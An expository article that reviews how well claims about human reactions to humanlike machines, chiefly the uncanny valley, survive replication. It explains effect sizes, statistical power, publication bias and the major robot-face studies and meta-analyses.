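# How well widely believed claims about human reactions to humanlike machines survive replication

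## The claims and how they are retested

Humanlike machines are robots, animated figures and computer programs that look, move or talk like people. Psychologists and engineers have run experiments on how people react to them for more than thirty years, and several claims from this research are now repeated as fact in textbooks, design guides and news stories about AI. Some of these claims are based on a single small experiment, and one comes from an essay that presented no data. Researchers check well-known claims by replicating them, which means testing the same claim again on new data.

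Six claims come up again and again:

- People like robots and artificial figures better the more humanlike these are, until the likeness is almost complete, at which point liking drops. This dip is the uncanny valley, which the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori sketched as a graph in 1970.
- The unease has a known psychological cause. The main candidates are category confusion (trouble deciding whether something is a human or a machine), perceptual mismatch (features that differ in realism, such as glassy eyes in a lifelike face) and mind perception (the sense that a machine has feelings or plans).
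- People automatically apply social rules to computers, to the point of being polite to them. This is the theory that Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA, which Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, ranks as the most important theoretical contribution to the study of how people use computers.
- Lonely people are more prone to anthropomorphism: they see more human qualities in gadgets and other things that are not human.
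- People show algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is at least as good.
- Chatbots that seem more human win more trust.

These claims cover several kinds of machines. A humanoid robot has a head, arms and a torso but is plainly a machine, while an android has skin, hair and a face meant to pass for a person's. Virtual characters exist only on a screen, as in animated films and video games. A chatbot may have no body or face, so its human-likeness lies in its wording, name or voice. Researchers usually measure human-likeness by asking people to rate it, but ratings of an android's face and a chatbot's conversation measure different things, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

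### Direct and conceptual replication

A direct replication keeps the procedure as close to the original as possible, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with different materials, measures or technology. According to *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), researchers usually use direct replication to check whether a finding is genuine and conceptual replication to learn whether it generalises.

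A large direct replication that finds no effect casts doubt on the original result, because little has changed apart from the participants and the date. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret. The original finding may have been wrong, it may have been right but not apply to the new case, or the new materials may have been poor. For example, FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a single retest of the 1999 experiment on politeness to computers. That retest used robots and failed, which is stronger evidence against politeness to robots than against the 1999 result.

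Some psychologists prefer conceptual replication. *Glanceable Data Visualizations for Older Adults* (2024) summarises Stroebe and Strack's view that a theory has better support if it survives in varied settings and populations than if it survives a repeat of the same procedure. That seems right for successes, but failures are often treated differently. In *Replicability, Robustness, and Reproducibility in Psychological Science*, Nosek, Hardwicke and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers tend to count a positive conceptual replication as support for a theory, but a negative one as only a limit on where the theory applies. A theory tested only in this way can gain support but hardly lose any. Nosek and colleagues reserve "replication" for tests in which either outcome would change confidence in the original finding, and they consider the distinction between direct and conceptual replication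 counterproductive.

No replication is exact, and closeness to the original is a matter of degree. Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026), in *Replication Studies*, compare each replication with its original on eight dimensions: stimuli, task, procedure, interface, environment, data, participants and analysis. Each can be identical, similar or different. Among 86 replications in data visualisation, they found that researchers often kept the task and changed much of the rest.

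The distinction is still worth keeping for reactions to machines, because the machine is part of the procedure and machines go out of date. In *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) looked for replications of user studies at 13 computing venues between 2016 and 2025. They found 24 papers, all of them conceptual replications. The conference that published almost half of them tells authors not to reuse outdated technology simply because the original study used it. This is sensible advice for studying how people behave now, but replications that follow it don't test whether the old result was true of the old machines.

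### Effect size, power and the missing studies

Suppose that 20 people rate their trust in a plain chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7, and 20 others rate a chatbot with a name and a chatty manner. The averages are 4.3 and 4.8. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a rating from its group's average, is 1.25 points. The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

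*d* = (4.8 − 4.3) / 1.25 = 0.4

The division makes studies with different rating scales comparable. A *d* of 0.4 is a modest effect. If someone picked one person at random from each group, the user of the chatty chatbot would give the higher rating about 61% of the time, against 50% if the design made no difference. A related statistic, *g*, is *d* corrected for small samples, which here would lower the value by about 2%. Large replication projects often report a correlation, *r*, instead. With two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.4 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.2.

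Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a significant difference when an effect of a given size is real. If the true effect in the chatbot example is 0.4, a study with 20 people per group has power of a little under 25%, so about three in four such studies would miss the effect. Reaching the usual target of 80% takes about 100 people per group, or about 390 if the true effect is 0.2.

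Low power also inflates published effects when journals prefer positive results. With 20 people per group, a difference is significant only if the observed *d* is above roughly 0.64. If journals publish only significant results, every published study of that size that supports the chatty chatbot will overstate the true 0.4 by more than half. This preference for positive results is called publication bias, and there is good evidence that it is common in psychology. Nosek and colleagues report that the median power of published studies is often below 50%, yet 90% or more of primary outcomes are significant. Those two figures are hard to reconcile unless many null results went unpublished or many researchers adjusted their analyses until they found a significant result.

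Researchers can adjust their analyses in this way without being dishonest. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes and tests each at the 5% level has about a 23% chance of at least one significant result even when there are no real effects. Preregistration limits this problem by having researchers record their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data. Readers can then tell a planned test from a lucky find, and there is a record of the study even if nobody publishes it.

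A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average and gives more weight to the more precise ones. In the simplest version, a study with 200 people per group counts about ten times as much as one with 20. Researchers also check whether the results vary more than chance would produce, which would suggest that the effect depends on something that differs between the studies. But averaging cannot make up for studies that nobody published, and Nosek and colleagues warn that pooling studies of uneven quality can give a false sense of precision.

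The funnel plot is a rough check for the missing studies. Each study is a dot, with its effect size on the horizontal axis and its precision on the vertical. Large studies should cluster near the true value at the top, and small ones should scatter evenly to both sides below, forming an upside-down funnel. A gap in the lower corner where small null results belong suggests publication bias but doesn't prove it, because the true effect can also be larger in the small studies. This could happen, for example, if a small laboratory study uses an actual robot and a large online survey uses photographs.

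### How often findings in psychology replicate

Large replication projects give a starting figure for how much to doubt a famous finding before looking at its own record. The best known, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals, 97% of which had originally reported significant results. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. *Many Labs 2* (2018) tested 28 classic and contemporary findings on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories.

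The newest large project is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect, so small samples cannot explain most of the failures to replicate.

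| Project | What the teams retested | Significant in the original direction | Size of the effect on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 100 psychology studies | 36% | about half the original |
| Camerer and colleagues | 21 social science experiments | 62% | half the original |
| *Many Labs 2* | 28 psychology findings | 54% | not given here |
| Tyner and colleagues, all fields | 164 papers | 49% | median *r* of 0.10, against 0.25 |
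| Tyner and colleagues, psychology only | 58 papers | 49% | median *r* of 0.11, against 0.29 |

Converted to *d*, the overall effect size in SCORE fell from roughly 0.5 to roughly 0.2. Nosek and colleagues report a higher success rate, 64% across 307 replications, but 101 of those tested correlations between personality traits and life outcomes, which replicated 90% of the time. About half of the other replications succeeded.

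So it is fair to start from even odds that a claim will replicate, and to expect any real effect to be half its published size or less. SCORE drew on papers from 2009 to 2018, and the Center for Open Science, in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), notes that later reforms may have raised the replication rate. This matters less for the claims about machines, since most of the studies that made them famous are at least as old. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe a project from September 2026 in which teams reran the analyses of 64 articles from 2024 and 2025 on the same data. The teams could fully reproduce 58.2% from the final dataset and 28.4% from the raw data. These rates measure reproducibility and cannot show whether new participants would react in the same way.

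There are reasons to put the odds somewhat below even for claims about humanlike machines. In the 2015 project, studies with more surprising results were less likely to replicate (a correlation of −0.24, from an exploratory analysis), and politeness to a desktop computer is a surprising result. Robot research also has the weaknesses that caused replication problems in other fields. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, compared its practices with those of fields that have replication problems and asked whether it faces the same ones. *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* lists small samples and low power among the field's faults, and adds that replications are rare because laboratories use many different robots, often proprietary or expensive. On the other hand, some of the six claims now rest on dozens of studies, and even odds for a single finding are a poor guide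 to those claims.

### What counts as holding up

Even with a replication in hand, success is partly a matter of definition. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to the SCORE results and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested such criteria in simulations modelled on the same data and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm answer. When the original and the replication were combined with a correction for bias, the estimate landed much closer to the replication. It therefore makes sense to judge a claim on its whole record, with most weight on large and preregistered tests. Four verdicts are possible:

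- A claim *held up* if well-powered retests find the effect in the same direction, for the claim as people usually state it. Some shrinkage is normal and does not count against it.
- A claim *held up in a narrower form* if the effect appears only for certain people, machines or measures, or is so much weaker that the usual wording misleads. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-repeat of a 2019 experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational human style, is a small example: the earlier findings replicated in part, with generally smaller effects.
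- A claim *did not replicate* if retests that could have detected the effect found none, or found one too small to matter.
- A claim is *not yet properly tested* if nobody has retested it, or if the retests were too small or too unlike the original to settle anything.

The last two are easy to confuse. As the statistics blog Data Colada puts it, "Inconclusive replications are not failed replications." One test it recommends, called "small telescopes", checks whether the new data rule out any effect that the original study was big enough to detect. By convention, the threshold is the effect that the original had a one-in-three chance of finding. For a study with 20 people per group, that is a *d* of about 0.5. If a retest with 100 people per group measured 0.05, it would rule out 0.5, and the claim would have failed. The same result with only 20 per group would not rule out 0.5, so the question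 would stay open.

### What a failure can mean

A claim can fail a retest for three reasons. The effect may never have existed, and the original result was due to chance. It may have been real but faded, as novelty effects do once people get used to a technology. Or it may depend on conditions that the retest did not meet.

Researchers whose findings fail to replicate often blame differences in conditions, but the general evidence offers little support for that explanation. The Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated* reports that the findings that failed in *Many Labs 2* did so with little variation across samples and settings. If hidden conditions were responsible, the effects should have appeared in some places and not in others. Nosek and colleagues describe a further test, in which Ebersole and colleagues reran ten replications that critics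 had faulted, using very large samples, once with the earlier protocol and once with a version that experts had revised. The revision made little or no difference.

Those projects don't settle whether effects fade over time, because they varied the participants and the setting, usually within a few years. A desktop computer of the 1990s and a chatbot of 2026 are different objects, and the people using them have different habits. Tyner and colleagues raise the same difficulty with politics, asking whether a repeat of a 2009 study that used President Obama as its example should use Obama again or the current president. The answer depends on which feature of the example was supposed to matter, and theories about machines seldom specify that.

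The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 did not respond to computers socially, while older adults did, particularly those aged 43 to 51. People who grew up with computers may have lost a reaction that their parents' generation still has, or middle-aged people may always have reacted more strongly than young ones. Comparing age groups at one time cannot distinguish these explanations, so it cannot show whether the effect has faded. A better test would run the original procedure today on both the original type of machine and a current one. If the effect appeared only with the old machine, it would depend on the technology. If it appeared with neither, then either people have changed or the effect never existed, and only retests from the years in between could show which.

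## Do near-human faces and robots put people off?

Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, proposed the uncanny valley in 1970 in a three-page essay for an obscure Japanese journal. He had run no experiment. The authorised English translation, *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012), introduces the idea as something he had noticed about robots and illustrates it with toys, puppets and artificial hands.

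The horizontal axis of the graph is human-likeness. The vertical axis is *shinwakan*, a rare Japanese word that translators have rendered as "familiarity", "affinity" and "likeability". An industrial robot arm is near the origin because people feel hardly anything for it. A toy robot with a face, two arms and two legs is halfway up the first hill because children grow attached to such toys. A realistic prosthetic hand is near the bottom of the valley. In Mori's account, it passes for a real hand until someone shakes it and feels the cold skin and limp grip, and then affinity turns negative. A healthy person is at the second, higher peak. Mori advised designers to aim for the first peak, and his model was a wooden hand with graceful curves and no fingerprints, made by a carver of Buddhist statues.

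Mori gave no measurements, but later researchers have read approximate values off his drawing. Lay, Brace and colleagues (2016), in *Circling Around the Uncanny Valley*, put the first peak at 60–65% human and the lowest point at 75–80%. They also note that Mori placed his examples loosely, with a stuffed animal closer to the human end than a humanoid robot. In 2005 Mori had doubts about the second peak and suggested that some Buddhist statues might belong above living people.

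The curve combines four claims, and a study can support some of them without the others:

- *A first rise:* people like robots more as these go from plainly mechanical to moderately humanlike.
- *A fall:* beyond some point, more human-likeness means less liking.
- *A recovery:* liking climbs again as the likeness becomes complete.
- *A low point close to the human end:* the least liked figures are almost human.

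The usual claim that near-human machines repel us requires that affinity falls as machines become more humanlike and that it is lowest when they are almost human. A single creepy android is evidence for neither, because it doesn't show how people react to figures that are slightly more or less humanlike. The recovery in affinity after the low point may matter less for robot design than Mori's graph suggests. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, reads Mori as holding that androids cannot become indistinguishable from people, which leaves humanoids as the only robots that win affinity without the risk of seeming uncanny.

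### Early tests

Some of the first attempts to plot the curve used morphs, images that blend a robot with a human. In *Is the Uncanny Valley an Uncanny Cliff?*, Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues (2007) objected that some morphs showed things nobody could build, such as a robot whose shoulders faded into nothing. People might have disliked those images only because they were badly made.

In their own study, Bartneck and colleagues used 18 pictures, three in each of six categories: toy robots, humanoids, androids, computer-drawn women, real women, and real women with a slight green tint to the skin. Fifty-eight people from universities around Kyoto rated each picture for human-likeness and liking on seven-point scales. Toy robots averaged 5.1 for liking and humanoids 5.0, while real women averaged only 3.6. The paper gives conflicting figures for androids (3.7 in the list of category averages,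 4.2 from the three individual pictures), but neither is below the average for real women. The researchers concluded that liking fell as human-likeness increased and almost never recovered, so they proposed calling the valley a cliff.

That conclusion relies heavily on three photographs from a fashion magazine. One of the real women scored 5.0, about as high as the toy robots, and the other two scored 3.2 and 2.9. With different models, the result could easily have been a valley instead of a cliff. The 58 raters give a fairly precise average for each picture, but three pictures are weak evidence about real women in general, which is the problem stimulus sampling is meant to solve.

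Two years later, the same team tested live encounters instead of pictures. In *My Robotic Doppelgänger* (Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, 2009), 32 Japanese students sat a metre from the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, from an android copy of him called Geminoid HI-1, and from the same android wearing a visor with LED lights. Each asked the student one simple question, such as which university they attended. The students rated Ishiguro as clearly more humanlike than either version of the android, but their liking for the three did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.54). Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the uncanny valley should no longer hold back the development of realistic androids.

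The evidence was too thin for that. With 32 people who each rated all three, the study had 80% power only for differences of about half a standard deviation (of the differences between each person's own ratings), so it could have missed a smaller dislike of the android. It therefore counts as an inconclusive replication rather than a failed one. The team itself suggested that the students may also have judged the android as a robot and Ishiguro as a man, in which case a robot that is likeable for a robot could get the same score as a man who is likeable for a man. The visor didn't make the android look significantly less human, so the experiment in effect compared only two points on the curve.

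A study can miss the uncanny valley if its pictures cover too narrow a range. If every face is more humanlike than those at the low point, liking will rise with human-likeness and the researchers will report no dip. Mathur, Reichling and colleagues argue in *Uncanny but not confusing* that this explains part of the disagreement among early studies, many of which used as few as three images from the very human end of the scale.

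### Eighty robots and an investment game

Maya Mathur, a biostatistician, and David Reichling, a physiologist, tried to avoid both problems in a 2016 study in the journal *Cognition*. As Discover's *When Does an Android Become a Creepazoid?* describes, they searched Google Images for phrases such as "robot face" and took the first 80 pictures that met fixed criteria, which did not include how creepy the robot looked. Each robot had to be built to interact with people, and they excluded toys and copies of famous people.

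Mathur and Reichling had one group of online participants rate how mechanical or humanlike each robot's face looked, and a separate group of 342 rate how friendly and enjoyable, or how creepy, it might be to interact with the robot. They used different people because someone who answers both questions may guess that the answers ought to be related. As the faces looked more humanlike, liking rose, then dropped well below neutral, then recovered for the most humanlike robots. The curve looked nearly the same when they kept only the faces that showed little emotion, so a few cheerful-looking faces had not produced it.

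They also used an investment game from economics to test whether the dislike affected behaviour. Atlas of Science's *New study of robot faces helps resolve debate over "Uncanny Valley"* explains the rules. The player starts with imaginary money and can send any part of it to the robot in the picture. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the robot then supposedly decides how much to give back. If a player sends 10 units, the robot has 30 to share. If it returns half, the player gains 5, and if it returns nothing, the player loses 10. The amount sent therefore measures trust. Players expected a real bonus for doing well.

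Across all 80 faces, the players sent less to robots in the middle of the range than to mechanical ones, and sent the most to the most humanlike. But this dip in trust disappeared when Mathur and Reichling looked only at the 50 faces with little emotion. A more controlled test, using digitally made faces that ran from machine to human, again found a dip in liking but no clear dip in trust. The study is therefore good evidence that liking dips, but only weak evidence that trust does. Mathur told Discover that trust seems to depend more on context.

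### Six attempts to produce the effect

A group in Helsinki showed people pictures of robots meant to be uncanny, to measure how they affected people's decisions. The results were inconclusive, and the researchers suspected that the pictures hadn't unsettled anyone. The group's paper, *Evaluating the replicability of the uncanny valley effect* (Palomäki, Kunnari and colleagues, 2018), reports six studies with 1,343 participants that looked for pictures that did unsettle people.

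In every study, each person saw one picture and rated it from 1 to 7 on six to ten qualities, such as "creepy", "pleasant" and "repulsive".

| Study | Participants | Pictures | Lower ratings for the supposedly uncanny pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 221 library users in Finland | computer-made human, robot and two morphs | none after correction for multiple tests |
| 2 | 172 library users in Finland | the same, plus a photograph of a man | on "scary" and "creepy" only |
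| 3a | 125 people in Finland | four real robots and a man | on all eight qualities (seven after correction) |
| 3b | 260 online workers in the US | as in 3a | on all eight qualities |
| 4a | 170 people from Finnish student mailing lists | two robots, a robot–actor morph and a man | on seven of eight qualities |
| 4b | 395 online workers in the US | as in 4a | on four of six qualities (two after correction) |

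The pictures in Studies 1 and 2 came from a 2015 experiment by Ferrey and colleagues, in which people disliked morphs halfway between a human and a robot. Palomäki and colleagues compared the two morphs with the unblended human and robot. In Study 1, people rated the morphs as slightly more disgusting and less friendly, but neither difference survived correction for multiple tests, and with nine ratings per picture, one or two results below the 5% threshold are unsurprising. About 110 people saw a morph and about 110 saw an unblended figure, which gives 80% power to detect a *d* of roughly 0.4 on any single rating, so a large effect on creepiness would probably have shown up.

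Study 2 did find that people rated the morphs as scarier and creepier, and both results survived correction. However, these qualities differed from the ones in Study 1, and there was still no dip in how pleasant or nice people found the figures. The effect across the two studies is better described as inconsistent than absent. Both studies were also conceptual replications. In the original experiment, each person saw all the images and rated them on a continuous slider, so participants could compare a morph with its neighbours. Perhaps the morphs look odd only in that comparison.

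Studies 3a and 3b used photographs of real robots. Two other researchers, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Krämer, had already asked people about a large set of robot pictures and sorted them by how uncanny they seemed. Palomäki and colleagues took four robots from that set, including one from the uncanny end, and added a photograph of a man. They then tested for a valley with a contrast, which is a weighted sum of the average ratings:

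*C* = 0.75 × robot 1 + 0.5 × robot 2 + 0.25 × robot 3 + 1 × human − 2.5 × uncanny robot

The positive weights add up to 2.5, so this is the same as

*C* = 2.5 × (weighted average of the other four − uncanny robot)

In the American sample, *C* for pleasantness was 5.8, which means the uncanny robot scored about 2.3 points lower than the others on a seven-point scale, a very large difference. In the Finnish sample, the difference was about 1.2 points.

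But the contrast doesn't test for the shape of a valley. Suppose the man and the three ordinary robots all score 4 for pleasantness and the uncanny robot scores 2. Then *C* is 5, close to the real result, even though the ratings don't rise at the start or depend on human-likeness anywhere. Any widely disliked picture in the fourth position would produce a similar result, including an unpleasant photograph of a person. This matters here because Palomäki and colleagues acknowledge that the uncanny robot seemed to have an angry expression, and they thought people might have mistaken it for a human being. Studies 3a and 3b do show that a picture earlier raters found uncanny also put off new raters in two countries.

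Palomäki and colleagues used their own judgement to choose the pictures for Studies 4a and 4b. They chose Honda's humanoid Asimo, because it had a reputation for being cute, and a man's portrait from a research database. For the uncanny pair, they chose the robot Sonny from the film *I, Robot* and an internet image that merges Sonny's face with George Clooney's. The uncanny pair was rated worse on most measures in Finland and on fewer in the United States, where only the differences for "creepy" and "repulsive" remained significant after correction. The researchers concluded that lifelike pictures produce the effect more reliably than computer-made morphs. They may be right, but the Clooney image is itself a morph, and they say they don't know why it produced the effect when the other morphs didn't.

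### When the test assumes its answer

Lay and colleagues had described the underlying problem two years earlier. Researchers tend to assume that a figure is eerie because it looks nearly human, and then to count it as part of the uncanny valley because it is eerie. Results from pictures chosen this way can confirm that certain pictures are creepy, but not that creepiness peaks at a particular degree of human-likeness. People would also find an ugly or badly made robot creepy, however human it looked.

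They recommend breaking the circle by using at least five steps between non-human and human, and by establishing human-likeness independently of the other ratings. They also recommend measuring both eeriness and another emotional response, such as warmth, and testing whether the relation departs from a straight line. Of 33 studies published between 2005 and 2016, only seven did all of this. The location of the dip varied among these seven, and in several the eeriest images were at the midpoint of the scale rather than near the human end.

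Studies 3a and 3b would fail the test because nobody in them rated how human the five figures looked. Still, Palomäki and colleagues had a reasonable case for choosing pictures that had already unsettled people. A researcher who wants to know whether an uncanny robot changes people's moral judgements needs a robot that people find uncanny. Morphing two images according to a theory doesn't guarantee this, as the team's first two studies showed, and few tested pictures were available to reuse. The circularity matters only if someone cites the result as proof of Mori's curve.

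Researchers can easily select faces that favour an uncanny valley by accident. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, a study of how people treat machines, selected its faces in two stages. It started with five robots, found through a web search, that people had described as uncanny. It used deep learning to make each face more human and a graphics editor to make it more mechanical, then ran a first study to identify which of the five series best reproduced the valley. This is a good way to get working materials, but the chosen series will show a valley more or less by design, so it shouldn't count as a further replication.

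### The curve in 182 faces

The most informative test so far is the larger study that Mathur, Reichling and colleagues published in 2020. They preregistered it and collected data at six universities and colleges in the United States, Hungary, the Netherlands and Italy. The 358 participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21.5.

The set contained the faces of 122 robots and 60 real people, all seen from the front. At least 26 pilot raters judged each face. The team kept only faces with a roughly neutral expression and made sure they covered the whole range of human-likeness, with at least 20 in every 50-point stretch of a scale from −100 ("extremely mechanical") to +100 ("extremely human-like"). Participants rated human-likeness in one session and liking in another about two weeks later, with a different task in between to make them less likely to remember their earlier answers.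 For liking, they imagined asking the robot a question at a museum's information desk and rated how friendly and enjoyable, or how creepy, this might be, again from −100 to +100.

Mathur and colleagues then fitted a curve to the average ratings of the 182 faces, adjusting for small remaining differences in expression. They used a polynomial, a sum of powers of human-likeness, and selected six powers using a statistical criterion that penalises extra terms. Such a curve can turn up to five times, so it could have shown one valley, several or none.

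It showed one valley. Mori's percentages and the −100 to +100 scale are easier to compare after a conversion in which 0 becomes 50% human:

| Part of the curve | Mori's drawing, as Lay and colleagues read it | Mathur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First peak | clearly liked, at 60–65% human | liking of −18.0, at −80.9 (about 10% human) |
| Low point | negative, at 75–80% human | liking of −67.4, at −23.6 (about 38% human) |
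| Second peak | the highest point, a healthy person | liking of 59.6, at 93.2 (about 97% human) |

The fall is large, at 49 points, and the rise after it is 127 points. Men and women produced nearly identical curves. The circularity objection is much weaker here than it would be if the team had used a handful of famously creepy robots, because they chose the faces for coverage and neutral expression.

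Mori drew the low point among things that people could take for human at first glance, but in the data it falls among faces that people saw as more mechanical than human and almost always classified as robots. Part of the gap could arise because the scales differ. Mori's axis begins with an industrial arm, whereas even the most mechanical robot in this set had a face and was built for social use, so it would already lie some way along his axis. But that alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because for the low point to land at 75% on Mori's axis, the most mechanical face in the set would have to start at about 60%, where he drew the first peak.

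The first peak is also much lower than in the drawing. Even there the average reaction was mild dislike, and very few robots got a positive score. Mathur and colleagues therefore warn that following Mori's advice to keep robots plainly mechanical could also leave them unpopular. Bartneck and colleagues had found the opposite in 2007, when participants liked toy robots and humanoids best. The choice of robots probably explains much of the difference. The 2007 set included two commercial showpieces, Sony's robot dog Aibo and Honda's Asimo, while the 2020 set had a broad range of robots with neutral faces. It seems that mechanical robots can be charming but most are not. The first rise remains poorly tested, because the peak is so close to the left edge of the data and neither set included machines without faces.

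The upper part of the recovery in the 2020 study consists largely of photographs of real people, who averaged 71.5 for human-likeness against −53.5 for the robots. The recovery therefore shows mainly that people like human faces more than robot faces. The 2016 study is better evidence that liking can recover for robots, because all 80 of its faces were robots and liking still rose again at the human end of the scale. However, few of those faces were in the most humanlike range, so the team added real people to the later study.

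Two further details limit what we can conclude from the curve. The question about liking put "friendly" and "creepy" at opposite ends of one scale, so a very low score could mean that a face was eerie or merely unpleasant. Lay and colleagues had asked for separate measures for this reason. The team also departed from its plan by analysing each face's average rating instead of every individual rating. The relation between human-likeness and liking was considerably weaker in the individual ratings, which the team attributes to noise in how any one person judges human-likeness. Averaging is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but the resulting curve describes average reactions, and one person's reactions may follow it only loosely.

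This evidence supports a narrower form of Mori's claim. A dip in how much people like pictures of robot faces has appeared in two large sets chosen without regard to creepiness. *Understanding the Uncanny*, a picture-viewing experiment with 60 robots and people and 72 participants, also reports a clear and consistent valley. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, confirm an effect across pooled experiments. The "almost human" part of the claim has not held up, because the robots people dislike most in the best data are recognisable machines with some human features.

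### Androids, masks and avatars

The more recent *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* compares ratings of mechanical robots, androids and real people, with eight examples of each. People liked the androids least and found them the least friendly and least relaxing. The ratings show a dip somewhere between robots and people, but three categories are too few to locate it. On most of the ten questions, though, people placed the androids closer to the robots than to the humans, which agrees with the position of the low point in the 2020 curve.

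*When a feature becomes a bug* describes a study that began with 100 people rating generated pictures of eight faces, each in five versions from fully human to clearly robotic. Human-likeness affected how eerie most of the faces seemed. But the five versions did not always differ reliably from one another, so the researchers kept only three levels and two of the faces for their main experiment. Two faces are too few to separate the effect of human-likeness from the peculiarities of those faces, and the three magazine photographs in 2007 had the same problem.

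Virtual characters may avoid the uncanny valley by being unrealistic enough. In *Investigating Saccade-Onset Locked EEG Signatures of Face Perception during Free-Viewing* (2025), researchers worried that people might be looking away from the faces of their virtual-reality avatars because the faces were uncanny. They had people rate the humanness and eeriness of ten avatars and 30 other faces at three levels of realism. The avatars were rated closest to the unrealistic faces on both measures, and the researchers concluded that their avatars did not produce a strong uncanny valley effect.

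## Why two summaries of the uncanny valley research differ

Two meta-analyses of uncanny valley experiments from 2022 seem to disagree, although a summary of many experiments should be steadier than a single one, whose results depend heavily on which faces or robots the researchers chose. One found a strong negative reaction to near-human figures, with an average effect size of 1.01. The other was inconclusive about whether liking dips at all. They differ mainly because they covered different machines and counted different results as evidence of a valley. A 2015 review had already shown how much those choices matter.

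### A count of studies from 2015

*A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) started with 550 records and kept 17 articles. To count as a test of the valley, a study had to compare at least three levels of human-likeness.

Seven of nine studies found that people reacted more favourably as figures became more humanlike. Only one of eight found the dip, and it used pictures of hands. People found prosthetic hands eerier than mechanical or human ones, as Mori had. Kätsyri and colleagues set aside the results of two other studies whose curves resembled Mori's, because the low points were a character drawn to look ill and a zombie.

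The team counted significant results because most of the papers did not report effect sizes. This method is crude because it treats a study too small to find a dip the same as one that found good evidence against a dip. Suppose a dip exists and each of the eight studies had a 25% chance of detecting it. At most one study would then detect it about 37% of the time. If each study had an 80% chance, that would happen less than once in ten thousand tries. The count alone doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. But largely the same studies readily detected a steady rise, so any dip they missed was probably much smaller than the rise, or absent from the pictures they used.

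### An average of 247 effects

Diel and colleagues pooled 249 effects from 72 studies with usable data, reported in 56 papers available by March 2021. A positive effect means that people reacted worse to the supposedly uncanny figure than to whatever the study compared it with. After the team removed two outliers, the average was *g* = 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22). Both outliers pointed strongly against a valley (−2.95 and −2.77), but including them lowers the average only to 0.95.

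The paper gives several reasons to doubt that figure. The least precise quarter of the effects were on average more than twice as large as the rest, which made the funnel plot strongly lopsided. When Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise effects, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.68, and the remaining asymmetry fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051).

Part of the asymmetry may be an artefact of the arithmetic. In most of the studies the same people rated all the figures, and for these Diel and colleagues calculated the variance of an effect as

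*v* = 1/*n* + *d*²/(2*n*)

where *n* is the number of participants. The standard error is the square root of *v*. With 64 participants, an effect of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.13, and an effect of 2 has one of 0.22. Large effects therefore look less precise even when the studies are the same size, and dropping the least precise effects removes some large ones that had nothing wrong with them. So 0.68 may be too low a correction for publication bias.

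On the other hand, 26 of the 98 studies that otherwise qualified were left out because they did not report enough to calculate an effect size. This happened mainly when results were not significant. If the effects in those 26 studies averaged zero, the average across all 98 would be about 0.74. Neither adjustment is exact, but both leave a substantial effect.

Diel and colleagues answer the charge of publication bias with a p-curve, an analysis of how the significant *p*-values are distributed. Of the 213 significant results, 207 had *p*-values below 0.025, and the pattern was similar among the 66 least precise effects. If there were no real effects and researchers had published only chance findings, the *p*-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, with about half below 0.025. If researchers had adjusted their analyses until they got under the threshold, the values would bunch just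 below 0.05.

The p-curve is good evidence that selective reporting did not create the whole effect. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because it leaves out non-significant results and so cannot show how many are missing. The method also assumes independent results, but many of the 249 effects came from the same participants. Nor can a p-curve show which comparisons produced the small *p*-values, which matters because many of the comparisons don't test for a dip.

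The effects also varied widely. Chance accounted for only about 1% of the variation, and more than half of the variation was between effects from the same paper. Even after the team allowed for how researchers had made their pictures, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.95. If they follow a bell curve around 1, roughly one in seven would be zero or negative. Simply Psychology's *Uncanny Valley*, a page for students, nonetheless cites the meta-analysis as confirming that the effect is "large and reliable". The effect is large on average, but it depends too much on the materials and the questions to be called reliable.

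### What belongs in the average

Nearly half of the effects, averaging 1.20, came from studies that showed existing robots, animated characters and people. These pictures usually differ in expression, lighting and camera angle as well as in human-likeness, so an android might be rated badly because of a poor photograph. Only three of these studies used standardised images, and their four effects averaged 0.82, which was not significant. Diel and colleagues take this as a sign that uncontrolled differences limit the other results. That may be right, but four effects are few, and their confidence interval of −0.12 to 1.77 includes both zero and 1.20, so it hardly favours either view. The later curve from 182 standardised faces is much better evidence on this point.

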